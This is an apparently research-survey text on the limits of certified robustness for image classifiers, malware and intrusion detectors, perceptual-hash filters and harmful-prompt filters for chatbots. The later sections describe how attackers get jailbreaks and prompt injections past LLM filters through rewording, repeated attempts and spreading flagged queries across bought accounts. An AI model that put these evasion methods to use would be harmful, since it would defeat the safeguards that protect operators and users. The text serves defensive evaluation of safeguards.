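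Leino and colleagues say that ideally the network would abstain only on inputs unlike the data. Their basic training method doesn't aim for this directly, because it treats "abstain" as a wrong answer on every training picture but doesn't reward abstaining elsewhere. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that certifying correctness would require the true label when the model runs, and that no current method comes close to doing this.

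The K values must also be true upper limits. Brau and colleagues report that researchers who formally verified a program of this kind found exploitable flaws in the original implementation. In one demonstration, a model counted as certified on 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, even though the researchers found adversarial examples within that radius.

### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

Since the bird-or-bicycle contest lets a model abstain on any attack, a natural defence is to refuse inputs that do not resemble the training data. The simplest rule would refuse any picture more than a fixed distance from every training picture. If that distance were 0.5, the model would refuse a training picture brightened by 3 levels, and probably almost every new photograph, so it would fail the 80% requirement. A much larger distance would let in the attacks the rule was meant to stop.

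*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proved that, under certain assumptions, a better rule exists even if an attacker who knows the classifier chooses the test inputs. The rule needs labelled training data and a batch of unlabelled test inputs.

1. The operator trains a classifier h in the usual way.
2. The attacker, knowing h and the training data, chooses the test batch.
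3. The operator looks for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on nearly all the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs.
4. The system refuses every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such classifier remains.

Training data cannot determine an input's label if two classifiers fit that data equally well but disagree about the input. Searching a whole batch for such disagreements matters because an attacker who finds one error can submit it thousands of times. A single copy might look ordinary, but thousands of copies create a large disagreement for the search to find.

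When test inputs come from a fixed but arbitrary source, the guarantee limits the refusal rate on inputs from the training source plus the error rate on test inputs. With n training examples and n test inputs, the limit is roughly √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which classifiers of the chosen type can assign every possible combination of labels.

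For linear classifiers on CIFAR-sized pictures, the VC dimension d is 3,073. With 50,000 examples, √(d/n) is about 25%, and reaching 1% would take about 31 million examples. These figures leave out constants, so they only indicate the scale. Neural networks have far larger VC dimensions, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no method can improve on the √(d/n) rate in general.

The main result also assumes that some classifier of the chosen type gives the true label for every input and that true labels do not change after training. Only this assumption lets us draw conclusions about distant inputs. Suppose we know that the positive examples form a single interval on a line, and the training data has positives between 2 and 5 and negatives at 1 and 7. We can then safely label 1,000 as negative, although it is far from all the data, and need to refuse only inputs between 1 and 2 or between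 5 and 7. Nobody knows a comparably simple rule for pictures of birds. If even the best available classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, we can't guarantee that errors and refusals will stay below a rate on the order of √0.01, or 10%.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024), which extends this line of work, also states that when an attacker chooses every test input, learning is possible only if the training and test labels are somehow related.

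The guarantee limits errors as a share of the whole batch, which also matters for a security claim. If an image filter receives 100,000 pictures a day and the guarantee allows 1% errors, the filter may mislabel up to 1,000 of them. An attacker who submits 50 pictures could succeed with all of them, and the guarantee would still hold. The contest's standard of no confident mistakes is much stricter.

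The number of refusals among attacked inputs has no useful limit either, since the system may have to refuse everything if the test inputs are completely unlike the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the method once a day on an offensive-image detector and sending the refused pictures for inspection. That could catch a wave of similar attacks after the fact but would not stop the first ones.

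Goldwasser and colleagues ran small experiments. They trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case letters and capitals. In another test, they repeated letters that the classifier got wrong. The simplest version of their variant that needs no labels was highly accurate on the letters it agreed to classify, and those it refused were mostly capitals in the first test and repeated errors in the other. Practical detectors without such a guarantee have done worse. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a study in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten detectors they examined.

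*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that classifiers that can abstain have a trade-off between performance on ordinary inputs and robustness to attacks, whatever rule determines when they abstain.

### Certificates based on generative models

A generative model offers a way to describe large, realistic changes. It turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. Small changes to the code may turn a bird's head or change the light, which can move thousands of pixel values a long way. If G is the generator, f the classifier and z a code, a certificate could state that

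f(G(z′)) = f(G(z)) for every z′ with ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ r.

This certificate covers every picture the generator makes from a code within r of z. If codes have 100 numbers, these pictures form a surface of at most 100 dimensions inside the 3,072-dimensional cube, so their volume is zero. The certificate may still cover more of what an attacker would submit than a ball around the picture does.

An ordinary pixel certificate can prove such a statement only for small changes. If the generator moves a picture by at most 50 units for each unit of change in the code, a pixel radius of 0.5 gives a code radius of 0.5/50 = 0.01, and every picture this covers was already within the pixel radius. To cover larger changes, the proof has to pass the whole range of codes through the generator and the classifier together, which makes the network to be verified larger and the bounds harder to keep tight.

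The result also depends on how well the generator represents the possible attacks. A new photograph may have no code that reproduces it exactly, and an attacker can make images with 3D software, a different generator or a camera. Attackers already use learned latent spaces too. *SCOOTER* cites attacks that limit the change in such a space, to keep the picture's meaning consistent, but do not limit the change in pixels.

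Distance between codes has the same problem as distance between pixels, because a code within r of a bird's code might produce a bicycle. An attacker can also look for a code where the classifier is already wrong and gives the same wrong answer for nearby codes.

*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), which uses a generative model to make attacks, concludes that it is unclear how even to define a provable defence against unrestricted attacks. Such a defence can be defined precisely if the generator and the range of its input codes are fixed, but that problem is narrower than the bird-or-bicycle contest, where the attacker may submit any picture that people recognise.

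## Malware and intrusion detectors when the attacker picks the starting input

An attacker who can make only small changes may still be free to choose which input to change. Robustness tests usually don't account for this choice, because researchers draw the starting inputs from a test set and report an average. A malware author with many malicious programs can start from the one the detector handles worst.

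Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, certified a malware detector based on MalConv, a neural network that reads a Windows program as a sequence of bytes and labels it malicious or benign. They report a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes, meaning that for 91% of the test files, the label is correct and no combination of 128 single-byte insertions, deletions or replacements can change it.

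### Smoothing by random deletion

The normally distributed noise used for images doesn't suit programs. A byte in a program is a code rather than a quantity, so adding 0.3 to it is meaningless. Inserting one byte also shifts all the later ones, so a position-by-position comparison would count almost the whole file as changed. Huang and colleagues therefore use edit distance, the smallest number of edits that turns one file into another.

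The method makes many copies of a file and deletes each byte of each copy with probability p. The network classifies what is left of each copy, and the method takes a vote over the results. In the main experiment p is 99.5%, so a copy of a 1 MB file keeps about 5,000 bytes. Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes of the file.

1. A copy loses all r of the replaced bytes with probability p^r.
2. Copies that lose them look the same whether they come from the original or the altered file, so the network's votes on them do not change.
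3. In the worst case, all the other copies, a share of 1 − p^r, switch their votes to the wrong label.
4. If a share μ of the copies voted for the label before the attack, at least μ − (1 − p^r) still do so afterwards. The label holds as long as this is at least one half.

Solving for the largest whole number of edits gives the certified radius:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − μ) / log p⌋.

Huang and colleagues proved that insertions and deletions weaken this bound no more than replacements do, so the radius covers any combination of the three.

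For a radius of 128 bytes, p^r is 0.995^128, or 0.526, so at least 97.4% of the copies must vote for the label. Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 138 bytes. The median for the test files was 137, so at least half were within a byte of that limit. A higher deletion rate raises the limit but leaves less of each file for the network to classify. At a deletion rate of 99.9%, the median radius was 688 bytes, but ordinary accuracy fell from 96.5% to 83.7%.

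Each certificate behind the 91% figure has an error probability of up to 5%, compared with 0.1% for most of the smoothed image classifiers. The figure also comes from only one of two datasets, Sleipnir2, which has 13,904 test files. The other, VTFeed, consists of files submitted to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. Huang and colleagues tested deletion rates only up to 99% on VTFeed. At that rate, no file can have a radius above 68 bytes, and ordinary accuracy had already fallen to 86.9%.

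### How much attackers change

A 128-byte change is large for some detectors. Security analysts often use a tool called YARA to search files for short telltale patterns. Huang and colleagues ran one commercial set of YARA rules on a sample of VTFeed files and found that 83% of the matches were each triggered by fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could evade most of those rules with fewer than 128 edits.

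Attacks on neural detectors usually change much more. The table gives the median size and success rates of each of five published attacks, first on Sleipnir2 and then on VTFeed. Huang and colleagues ran these tests with a deletion rate of 97%, which limits the certified radius to 22 bytes.

| Attack | What it changes | Median edit distance | Success, undefended | Success, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
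| HField | header fields that do not affect the program | 17 bytes | 0.6%, 1.0% | 0%, 0% |
| HDOS | header bytes that modern Windows ignores | 58 bytes | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Disp (white-box) | moves blocks of code to a new section | 17.2 KB | 73.8%, 94.1% | 56.7%, 74.5% |
| Slack (white-box) | overwrites unused regions | 34.7 KB | 57.9%, 96.0% | 85.3%, 43.9% |
| GAMMA | appends parts of harmless programs | 2.10 MB | 99.2%, 76.2% | 54.1%, 100% |

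Only the two header attacks typically stay within 128 bytes, and they almost never worked even against the undefended detector. The attacks that did work changed at least 130 times as many bytes. Smoothing made some of them less successful and others more successful, but no certificate covers changes this large. Huang and colleagues call certification against such attacks an open challenge.

One defense of the limit on edits is that it roughly measures the attacker's effort, because several attacks make small edits one after another and need more steps to make more edits. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, find it implausible that a malware author would take a random malicious file and make small changes to it. Malware authors control the whole file and need only a program that does its job. Some already encrypt the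 harmful part and vary the routine that decrypts it. Encrypting 10 KB of code with a new key changes nearly every byte, so an attacker can make thousands of edits with very little effort.

### Choosing the file

An attacker who stays within the limit of 128 edits can still choose which file to edit. The detector either mislabels or fails to certify 9% of the test files at this radius. If an attacker picks ten files at random, the probability that at least one is unprotected is 1 − 0.91^10, or 61%.

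An attacker with a copy of the detector can compute the certified radius of each file. On Sleipnir2, this took Huang and colleagues about 17 seconds per file at a deletion rate of 95%. At that speed, an attacker could rank 1,000 malicious programs by radius in less than five hours and try those with the smallest radii first, though a small radius does not guarantee that an attack will succeed. An attacker limited to 128 edits could also skip every file with a radius of at least 128, because no attack within that limit would succeed.

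The 9% of files that are unprotected includes both harmless and malicious files, but this attacker needs only malicious ones. At the main setting, the detector missed 6.8% of the malicious test files, or about 470 of 6,905, before anyone had edited them. If all the unprotected files were malicious, they would make up 18% of the malware. The unprotected share of malware is therefore between 6.8% and 18%.

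Gilmer and colleagues use the term "test set attack" for submitting unaltered inputs in the hope that the model gets one wrong. They warn that a defence that raises the ordinary error rate makes this attack easier. Smoothing had this effect here. At the same false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the undefended detector missed 1.8% of the malicious files, so smoothing almost quadrupled the number that pass without any editing.

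Larger radii do not help with these programs. Huang and colleagues also tested a rule that labels a file malicious if at least 5% of its copies are classified that way, and made the underlying network stricter to keep false alarms at 0.5%. The median radius rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell to 10 for harmless ones. This trade-off is sensible because attackers rarely want a harmless file to look malicious. But the detector still missed 6.6% of the malware.

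Certifying files as they arrive would not solve the problem either. Suppose the system accepts only files that it certifies as benign within a radius of 128 bytes. As with images, an attacker who stays within that radius cannot have changed the label. The attacker therefore has to start from a malicious program that the detector already misses, and there are many of them.

Gilmer and colleagues note that the usual robustness score is an average over a distribution of inputs rather than a worst-case guarantee. They distinguish between attackers who receive a starting input and attackers who choose one. They recommend treating every objectionable image as a possible starting point when evaluating a defence against people who want to get any such image onto a social network. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author who disagreed with part of the paper, argued that the total volume of errors matters little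 for security, and that it matters more whether attackers can find the errors easily and repeat them.

### The density-ratio bound

If attackers' choices differ only moderately from the test set, certified accuracy still limits their success. Let D be the distribution from which the test files come and Q the distribution of the files that attackers start from. Let B be the set of unprotected files, so D(B) is 9% in this example. Let M be the largest value of Q(x)/D(x) for any file x. It measures how much more common attackers can make a file than it is in the test distribution. Then

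Q(B) = Σ Q(x) = Σ [Q(x)/D(x)] · D(x) ≤ M · Σ D(x) = M · D(B),

where each sum runs over the files x in B.

If attackers choose files just as the testers did, M is 1 and at most 9% of their starting files are unprotected. If they can double the frequency of any file, the limit rises to 18%, and if they can multiply it by five, it rises to 45%. Once M exceeds 11.1, the limit is above 100% and is of no use to the operator.

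An attacker can easily make the bound uninformative. Suppose the attacker uses only 1% of the files, in the same relative proportions as in the test distribution. Each of these files is then 100 times as common as in the test distribution, so M is 100 and the bound is 900%. A better calculation would not help, because the chosen 1% may lie entirely within the unprotected 9%, leaving every starting file unprotected. More generally, if an attacker concentrates on a share s of the files in this way, the bound is D(B)/s, which is informative only when s is larger than D(B).

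To keep the limit at 5% against an attacker who uses 1% of the files, the operator would need D(B) to be at most 0.05%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 random test files without a single failure. Sleipnir2 has enough malicious files for such a test, but the detector fails on about 470 of them before anyone edits them.

The bound also assumes that every file an attacker might use has nonzero probability under D. A newly written program may have none, which makes M infinite. Existing programs can also be missing, because VTFeed counts a file as malicious if at least 40 of 68 antivirus products flag it, counts it as benign if none do, and leaves out the rest. A program that 20 products flag would be a natural choice for an attacker, but it can't appear in the test set.

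The bound is therefore useful mainly for ordinary shifts in the mix of files, when the operator has reason to believe that no kind of file will become more than two or three times as common.

### What attackers gain by choosing

In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) measured how much an attacker gains by choosing the starting inputs. The attacker had 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and wanted to make a network mislabel some of them, no matter which, with as few queries as possible. The attacker could see the network's score for each label but not its internals, and could change each pixel value by at most 0.05. The network was trained to resist attacks but had no robustness certificates.

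The attacker first alters pictures using their own models and submits each picture to the target network once. For the pictures that fail, the attacker then searches for better alterations by querying the network repeatedly. In the selective version, the attacker first submits the pictures that fooled more of their own models in fewer steps, and starts the search with the failed pictures whose scores were already closest to a wrong label.

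| Goal | Queries, random order | Queries, selected order |
|---|---|---|
| First success, single attempts | 11.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 successes, single attempts | 100.8 | 20.4 |
| 10 further successes, repeated queries | 26,336 | 1,248 |
| 100 further successes, repeated queries | 301,635 | 6,229 |

Selecting the starting inputs reduced the number of queries by a factor of 5 for the first ten successes and by a factor of 21 for the next ten. The advantage depends on the attacker's other models. When these had also been trained to resist attacks, selection reduced the queries for the first ten successes only from 26.0 to 11.8, because the attack already needed few queries when it tried inputs in random order.

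The attacker in this experiment had no access to radii and relied on indirect signs of weakness. Suya and colleagues did not test whether radii would rank images as well as those signs did, and they attacked image classifiers rather than malware detectors. But the results show that starting inputs can differ greatly in how hard they are to attack, and that attackers can recognise many of the easy ones in advance. The average effort per success on randomly chosen inputs would therefore badly overestimate the effort this attacker needs.

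### An intrusion detector with two gaps

A network intrusion detector looks for attacks in the traffic between computers. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) certifies detectors in which a language model reads a text description of a network connection, including its port and number of packets, and labels the connection as normal or as a type of attack. The experiments used LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have 8 billion parameters each.

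Li adds noise only to the features that a sender sets directly, such as the destination port and the sizes of outgoing packets. The smoothing theorem for images then applies to changes in those features. With noise level σ = 0.25 and 200 noisy copies, the largest l2 radius that can be certified is 0.456. As with images, the underlying model needs training on noisy inputs. On the first two datasets in the table, certified accuracy at radius 0.05 was 14 to 57% without this training and 68 to 100% with it.

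The threat model, however, uses l-infinity distance, and allows an attacker to change every controllable feature by up to 0.05 on a normalised scale. Li states that the l2 radii of 0.05 and 0.15 used for the main results do not fully cover this limit. If an attacker changes all 14 controllable features of a connection by 0.05, the l2 distance is 0.05 × √14, or about 0.187. The table shows how many connections have a correct label and a large enough radius, first for LLaMA3-8B and then for Qwen3-8B.

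| Dataset | Controllable features | l2 radius needed | Certified accuracy at 0.05 | Certified accuracy at the radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | 0.187 | 76%, 68% | 69%, 55% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 0.250 | 82%, 100% | 65%, 100% |
| RT-IoT2022, with extra noisy training | 27 of 83 | 0.260 | 76%, 69% | 66%, 65% |

The conversion therefore lowers the share of protected connections by up to 17 percentage points, and for most combinations about a third or more of the connections remain unprotected. The threat model also includes per-feature limits of 0.15 and 0.30. On CIC-IDS-2018, a limit of 0.15 requires a radius of 0.56, which is larger than any radius that can be certified at this noise level.

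The certificate does not cover some realistic changes, because the theorem applies only to changes confined to features the sender controls directly. Li excludes features that a sender influences only indirectly, such as the average rate of a connection, but a sender who adds packets may also change that rate.

The other gap is that the attacker chooses the starting input. Li certified 40 connections of each type where the data allowed, so each type has roughly equal weight in the average, whatever its share of real traffic. On CIC-IDS-2018, an average of 69.4% over four types could mean that one type has no protection and the other three average 92.5%. An intruder who can choose between overloading a server and guessing passwords will choose the method with the weaker protection. The operator therefore needs a separate figure for each type of attack, and 40 connections per type give only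 a rough estimate.

### An attacker with a fixed image

Some attackers cannot choose their starting input. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who wants to harass a particular person by posting a compromising picture of them. The attacker can crop or recolour the picture, but it must still show that person. If a filter reliably recognises that picture, its weaknesses on other pictures don't help the attacker.

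Platforms often look for known pictures with a perceptual hash, a short code that stays similar when a picture changes slightly. The platform stores the codes of pictures it wants to recognise and compares each upload's code with them. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces DualShield, which smooths this comparison. It adds noise to the stored picture and the upload many times and takes the majority verdict, "match" or "no match". The certified l2 radius is given by the same formula as for a smoothed classifier.

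This certificate applies to one pair of pictures, the stored reference and the copy the attacker starts from. If that copy is exact, the operator can compute the radius before any attack. The resulting claim is about a single picture, and an average over other pictures neither strengthens nor weakens it.

The average is still useful before the operator knows which picture an attacker will bring. If attackers' pictures occur in the same proportions as in the test set, M is 1, and the average gives the probability that a given attacker's picture is unprotected. But an attacker who is content to get any prohibited picture through the filter can, like the malware author, look for the one with the smallest radius.

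References differ in how easily an attacker can push a copy out of the matching range, so DualShield also strengthens each one. It slightly alters a picture before the owner publishes it, so that later copies match with more confidence. Across eight hashing systems, this raised the mean certified radius from 0.252 to 0.299. It also reduced the success rate of attackers with full knowledge of the system from 43.8% to 11.8%, averaged over three attack sizes.

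This step works only if attackers can get the altered version but not the original. It suits a photographer who wants to trace copies of new work, but is much less suitable for a harmful picture already circulating, because an attacker can start from an older copy, which has its own, possibly smaller, radius.

The certified radius is also less than a hundredth of the size of the smallest attack in the experiments, which used l2 sizes of 40, 90 and 180. Attackers with full knowledge succeeded 0.09% of the time at size 40, 4.6% at size 90 and 30.8% at size 180. The low success rates at the smaller sizes hold only for the attacks tested.

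No certificate covers cropping, rotation or compression, although they are among the simplest ways to disguise a picture. For SSCD, one of the eight systems, DualShield raised the share of copies that escaped detection after ordinary transformations from 0.5% to 23.6%, mainly because of cropping and rotation.

A filter that matches everything can also have a large radius for a known picture. The hashing system C-PDQ had a mean certified radius of 0.299 with DualShield, and none of the tested attacks succeeded against it. But it matched 100% of the unrelated picture pairs, with or without the defence. An operator who promises to recognise a particular picture therefore has to report the rate of false matches along with that picture's radius.

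## Repeated attempts against a filter for harmful prompts

A person who wants a forbidden answer from a chatbot can try again after every refusal. Many services put a filter in front of the language model to block harmful prompts, and a security claim about that filter has to cover all the attempts an attacker will make. A certificate can guarantee that some of these attempts fail. Whether any of the others succeeds depends on how likely each one is to work and how many the attacker gets.

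### Erase-and-check

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Attackers can compute strings of extra tokens that get a harmful prompt past a model's safeguards. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first certificates against such additions. Its method, erase-and-check, runs an ordinary filter on the prompt and on every version of it with up to d tokens removed, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these as harmful.

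1. An attacker adds at most d tokens to a harmful prompt P.
2. One of the versions that erase-and-check tests lacks exactly those tokens, so it is P itself.
3. If the filter catches P in its plain form, erase-and-check blocks the altered prompt, whatever the attacker added.

The certified detection rate is therefore the share of plain harmful prompts that the filter catches, and the operator can measure it without running any attack. Meta's language model Llama 2, used as the filter, caught 92% of 520 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller network that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, caught all of the 120 harmful requests kept out of its training. From this result, we can be 95% confident that its true rate for such requests is at least 97.5%.

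The computation required depends on where attackers may add tokens. The average AdvBench request has about 16 tokens, so adding 20 brings it to about 36.

| Where the attacker may add up to 20 tokens | Versions of a 36-token prompt to check |
|---|---|
| at the end | 21 |
| in one block anywhere | 531 |
| scattered anywhere | about 55 billion |

With DistilBERT on one GPU, protecting against a block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt. Protecting against scattered tokens took 4.6 seconds for four tokens and 28 seconds for six.

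Every extra version is also another chance for the filter to wrongly flag a harmless prompt. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the method passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. These were mostly general-knowledge questions, such as a request to describe Marie Curie's life, so they were easy to tell from harmful ones. A request like "Write a phishing email filter" is harder. If the filter flags "Write a phishing email", erase-and-check must also block the longer, harmless request, so the certificate guarantees a mistake, as it did for the digit recogniser certified at too large a radius.

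The certificate covers only added tokens. An attacker can instead reword the request, which creates a new prompt that the filter may miss. The attacker can search for such prompts much as a malware author searches for files that a detector misses.

### Newer certificates for prompts

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify a filter against token replacement. They make many copies of a prompt and, in each copy, replace each token with probability β, using either a blank mask or a random token. A language model judges each copy, and the filter blocks the prompt if the share judged harmful reaches a threshold. With GPT-4o as the judge and β = 10%, the average certified radius on 50 AdvBench requests was 2.00 tokens with masks and 2.02 with random tokens.

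The proof for masks works like the one for the malware detector that deletes bytes. Only the copies that mask all d changed tokens, a share β^d, are sure to keep their verdicts. If the judge called a share p of the copies harmful before the attack, the share afterwards is at least

p − (1 − β^d).

For two changed tokens and β = 10%, only 1% of the copies mask both, so even if every copy is flagged before the attack, only 1% are guaranteed to be flagged after it. Chen and colleagues therefore set the threshold at 46 copies in a million. With thresholds of 10% or 50%, the average radius fell to zero in the configurations they checked. The 46-in-a-million threshold is close to erase-and-check's rule that one suspicious version is enough, and it carries the same risk of false alarms. Chen and colleagues calibrated it on harmless prompts, but say this does not give an independent estimate of the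 false-alarm rate.

A much larger radius would be of little use for these short requests, because the researchers judged that changing about three tokens was enough, on average, to remove the harmful meaning. But the certificate requires judging one million copies of each prompt, and the two replaced tokens it covers are far fewer than the 20 that automated attacks commonly add. In a separate test with padding after the prompt, the certificate covered an average of 6.41 replacements within the smoothed text, which does not certify the filter against an added string of that length.

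An October 2026 paper, Thapliyal's *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, avoids random sampling. It studies a classifier that reads a text token by token and keeps a list of numbers, its state. At each step, the classifier multiplies the state by a matrix A and adds a term for the new token. A small change to every token's numerical representation disturbs the state at each step, and A carries the earlier disturbances forward. Let a be the largest row sum of the absolute values in A. After T tokens, the total disturbance is at most

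(1 − a^T)/(1 − a)

times the largest disturbance from a single step. If a is below 1, this factor stays bounded however long the text is. In the experiments, a was 0.999 with a training penalty and 1.091 without it. For 64 tokens, the factor is about 62 in the first case and 2,900 in the second.

The penalty raised the certified share of online comments from 41% to 59% at a radius of 0.0001. A typical typing error changes a word's representation by more than this, so the certificate does not cover even one misspelt word. The proof also applies only to this small classifier of toxic comments, not to the larger detector that Thapliyal built for harmful prompts. The detector caught every harmful prompt in tests with fixed attacks. But attackers who adapted to its scores got 93% of 30 plainly worded requests past it, and attackers who also knew its parameters got all 30 through. At its default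 threshold, it flagged 56% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects such as security and medicine.

### Attempts inside the certified set

Repeated attempts don't help an attacker who stays inside the certified set of a deterministic filter. Suppose erase-and-check uses a DistilBERT classifier that catches the plain request, and its certificate covers up to 20 tokens added at the end. Every ending of up to 20 tokens will then fail, even if the attacker tries ten million of them and knows exactly how the filter works. To succeed, the attacker has to add more tokens, put them elsewhere or change the request itself.

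Llama 2's answers vary from run to run, which makes its 92% detection rate harder to interpret. The filter might always miss the same 8% of requests, or it might miss every request 8% of the time. In the first case, resubmitting a prompt is pointless. In the second, the certificate still limits each attempt to an 8% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds could be up to 57%. An operator who uses a randomised filter therefore needs to know the detection rate for each request as well as the average.

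### Attempts that each have a small chance

If each attempt gets through with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A faster version of erase-and-check tests only a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It takes 0.03 seconds and caught more than 90% of attacked prompts in the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, but it has no certificate. If a particular prompt gets through 10% of the time and each submission draws a new random selection, the chance that at least one of ten submissions gets through is 65%. The full method would block the prompt every time if the filter catches its plain form.

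The formula can overestimate an attacker's success when p is an average over different requests. Suppose half of all requests get through 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is 1%, so the formula gives a 63% success rate after 100 attempts at each request, but the actual rate is 43%. The formula can also underestimate success, because attackers may learn from each refusal.

Anthropic published success rates for repeated prompt injection attempts in its February 2026 system card for the model Claude Opus 4.6. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. As VentureBeat reported, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the extra safeguards and 57.1%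 with them.

If the attempts had been independent, each with a 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would have reached 86% after ten attempts. The observed rate was lower, which suggests that some scenarios were much harder than others. Even so, a persistent attacker's success rate was more than four times the single-attempt rate. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5% per attempt.

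Later models may do better. Anthropic's June 2026 system card reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's external prompt-injection benchmark. A security claim would still require the attack success rate at the number of attempts the claim allows. That rate cannot be reliably extrapolated from the rate for a single attempt, because the way success grows with more attempts varies. The Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a crossover between polynomial and exponential growth in success as the number of sampled answers increases.

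### Errors in many certificates

Certificates based on random sampling each have a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is at most 0.001, a million certificates contain at most 1,000 faulty ones on average. A faulty certificate overstates the radius, but this does not by itself make the filter give an attacker a wrong answer.

This limit on the average holds even if the attempts are not independent. Attackers can choose each input after seeing all the earlier answers, provided that the system draws fresh noise after it receives the input. That noise has at most a 0.001 chance of producing a faulty certificate, whatever the input. If attackers know the noise in advance, they can search for an input for which it produces a faulty certificate, and the limit no longer applies.

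The operator can make the error probability much smaller while reducing the certified radius only slightly, even when that radius is the largest that smoothing can certify. With n noisy copies and an error probability of α, the largest certifiable radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). The table gives its values for 100,000 copies.

| Error probability of each certificate | Expected faulty certificates in a million | Largest possible radius |
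|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | at most 1,000 | 3.81σ |
| 0.000001 | at most 1 | 3.64σ |
| 0.00000001 | at most 0.01 | 3.56σ |

Reducing the error probability from 0.001 to 10⁻⁸ therefore lowers the largest possible radius only from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ, without any additional copies.

The token certificates of Chen and colleagues have a 1% error probability for each prompt and are not corrected for the number of prompts. The expected number of faulty certificates can therefore be as high as 0.5 among their 50 prompts and 10,000 among a million. Here, too, a correction would have little effect on the certified radius. With masks and β = 10%, the largest possible radius at their threshold is four tokens, and it remains four at an error probability of 10⁻⁸ per prompt if the million votes are unanimous.

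### Fresh noise and persistent attackers

If a classifier draws fresh noise each time, an attacker can submit the same input repeatedly until the noise happens to produce a wrong answer. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) compared smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers that draw new noise for each vote with versions that always reuse the same noise. As the number of attempts grew, the accuracy of the classifiers with new noise fell below that of the fixed-noise versions, even with 100 copies per vote.

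Repeated submissions are a danger when votes are close. Suppose there are two labels, and the classifier gives the correct one for 60% of the noisy copies of a picture. A vote over 100 copies then gives the wrong label about 1.7% of the time, and submitting the picture 100 times has an 82% chance of producing at least one wrong label. If the classifier is correct on 90% of the copies, a wrong majority almost never occurs. An operator can reduce the danger by having the classifier abstain on close votes, though an attacker may then force abstentions.

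Resubmitting the same prompt is useless if the noise is fixed, but Lucas and colleagues point out that fixed noise also removes the certificate if attackers know the noise. In their experiments, attackers with full knowledge did about equally well against fixed and fresh noise once each vote used at least five copies. This is evidence about only one attack. But another defence, which removes noise with a diffusion model, had an accuracy under attack of 88% with fresh noise and 67% with fixed noise.

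An operator who needs the certificate should therefore keep the noise unpredictable. The system can also store its answer to each input and return it whenever someone submits an identical input. Storing answers doesn't stop an attacker who changes one token or pixel each time, since every changed input gets a new draw of the noise.

### The price of a flagged query

Operators can also limit the number of attempts. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that attackers care less about the total number of queries than about the number that the system flags as harmful, because flagged queries can get an account suspended. They define an attack's cost as

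Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total and Q_flagged are the numbers of all queries and of flagged ones, c₀ is the basic cost of any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they estimate that c_flagged is 1,000 to 10,000 times c₀. Facebook, for example, let users put 1,000 photographs in an album but restricted an account for a day after seven violations.

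At least half the queries in the standard attacks that were measured were flagged. Redesigned versions of these attacks use fewer flagged queries but more harmless-looking ones. In a test on a commercial detector of adult images, one of the original attacks needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to reach a median change of 32 brightness levels per value. Its redesigned version needed 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. If each account can make seven flagged queries, the redesign reduces the number of accounts needed from 25 to 12.

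The experiment used images, so the numbers may differ for prompts. But it shows that a limit on total queries can fail to reflect the attacker's main constraint, the number of flagged queries, and that an attacker may need only a dozen accounts to get around a limit on flagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues note that people sell such accounts.

### Detectors that remember past queries

Attackers who refine an input step by step usually submit many similar versions, which an operator can look for. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries to recognise such sequences. It also introduced "query blinding", a class of attacks designed to evade such detectors.

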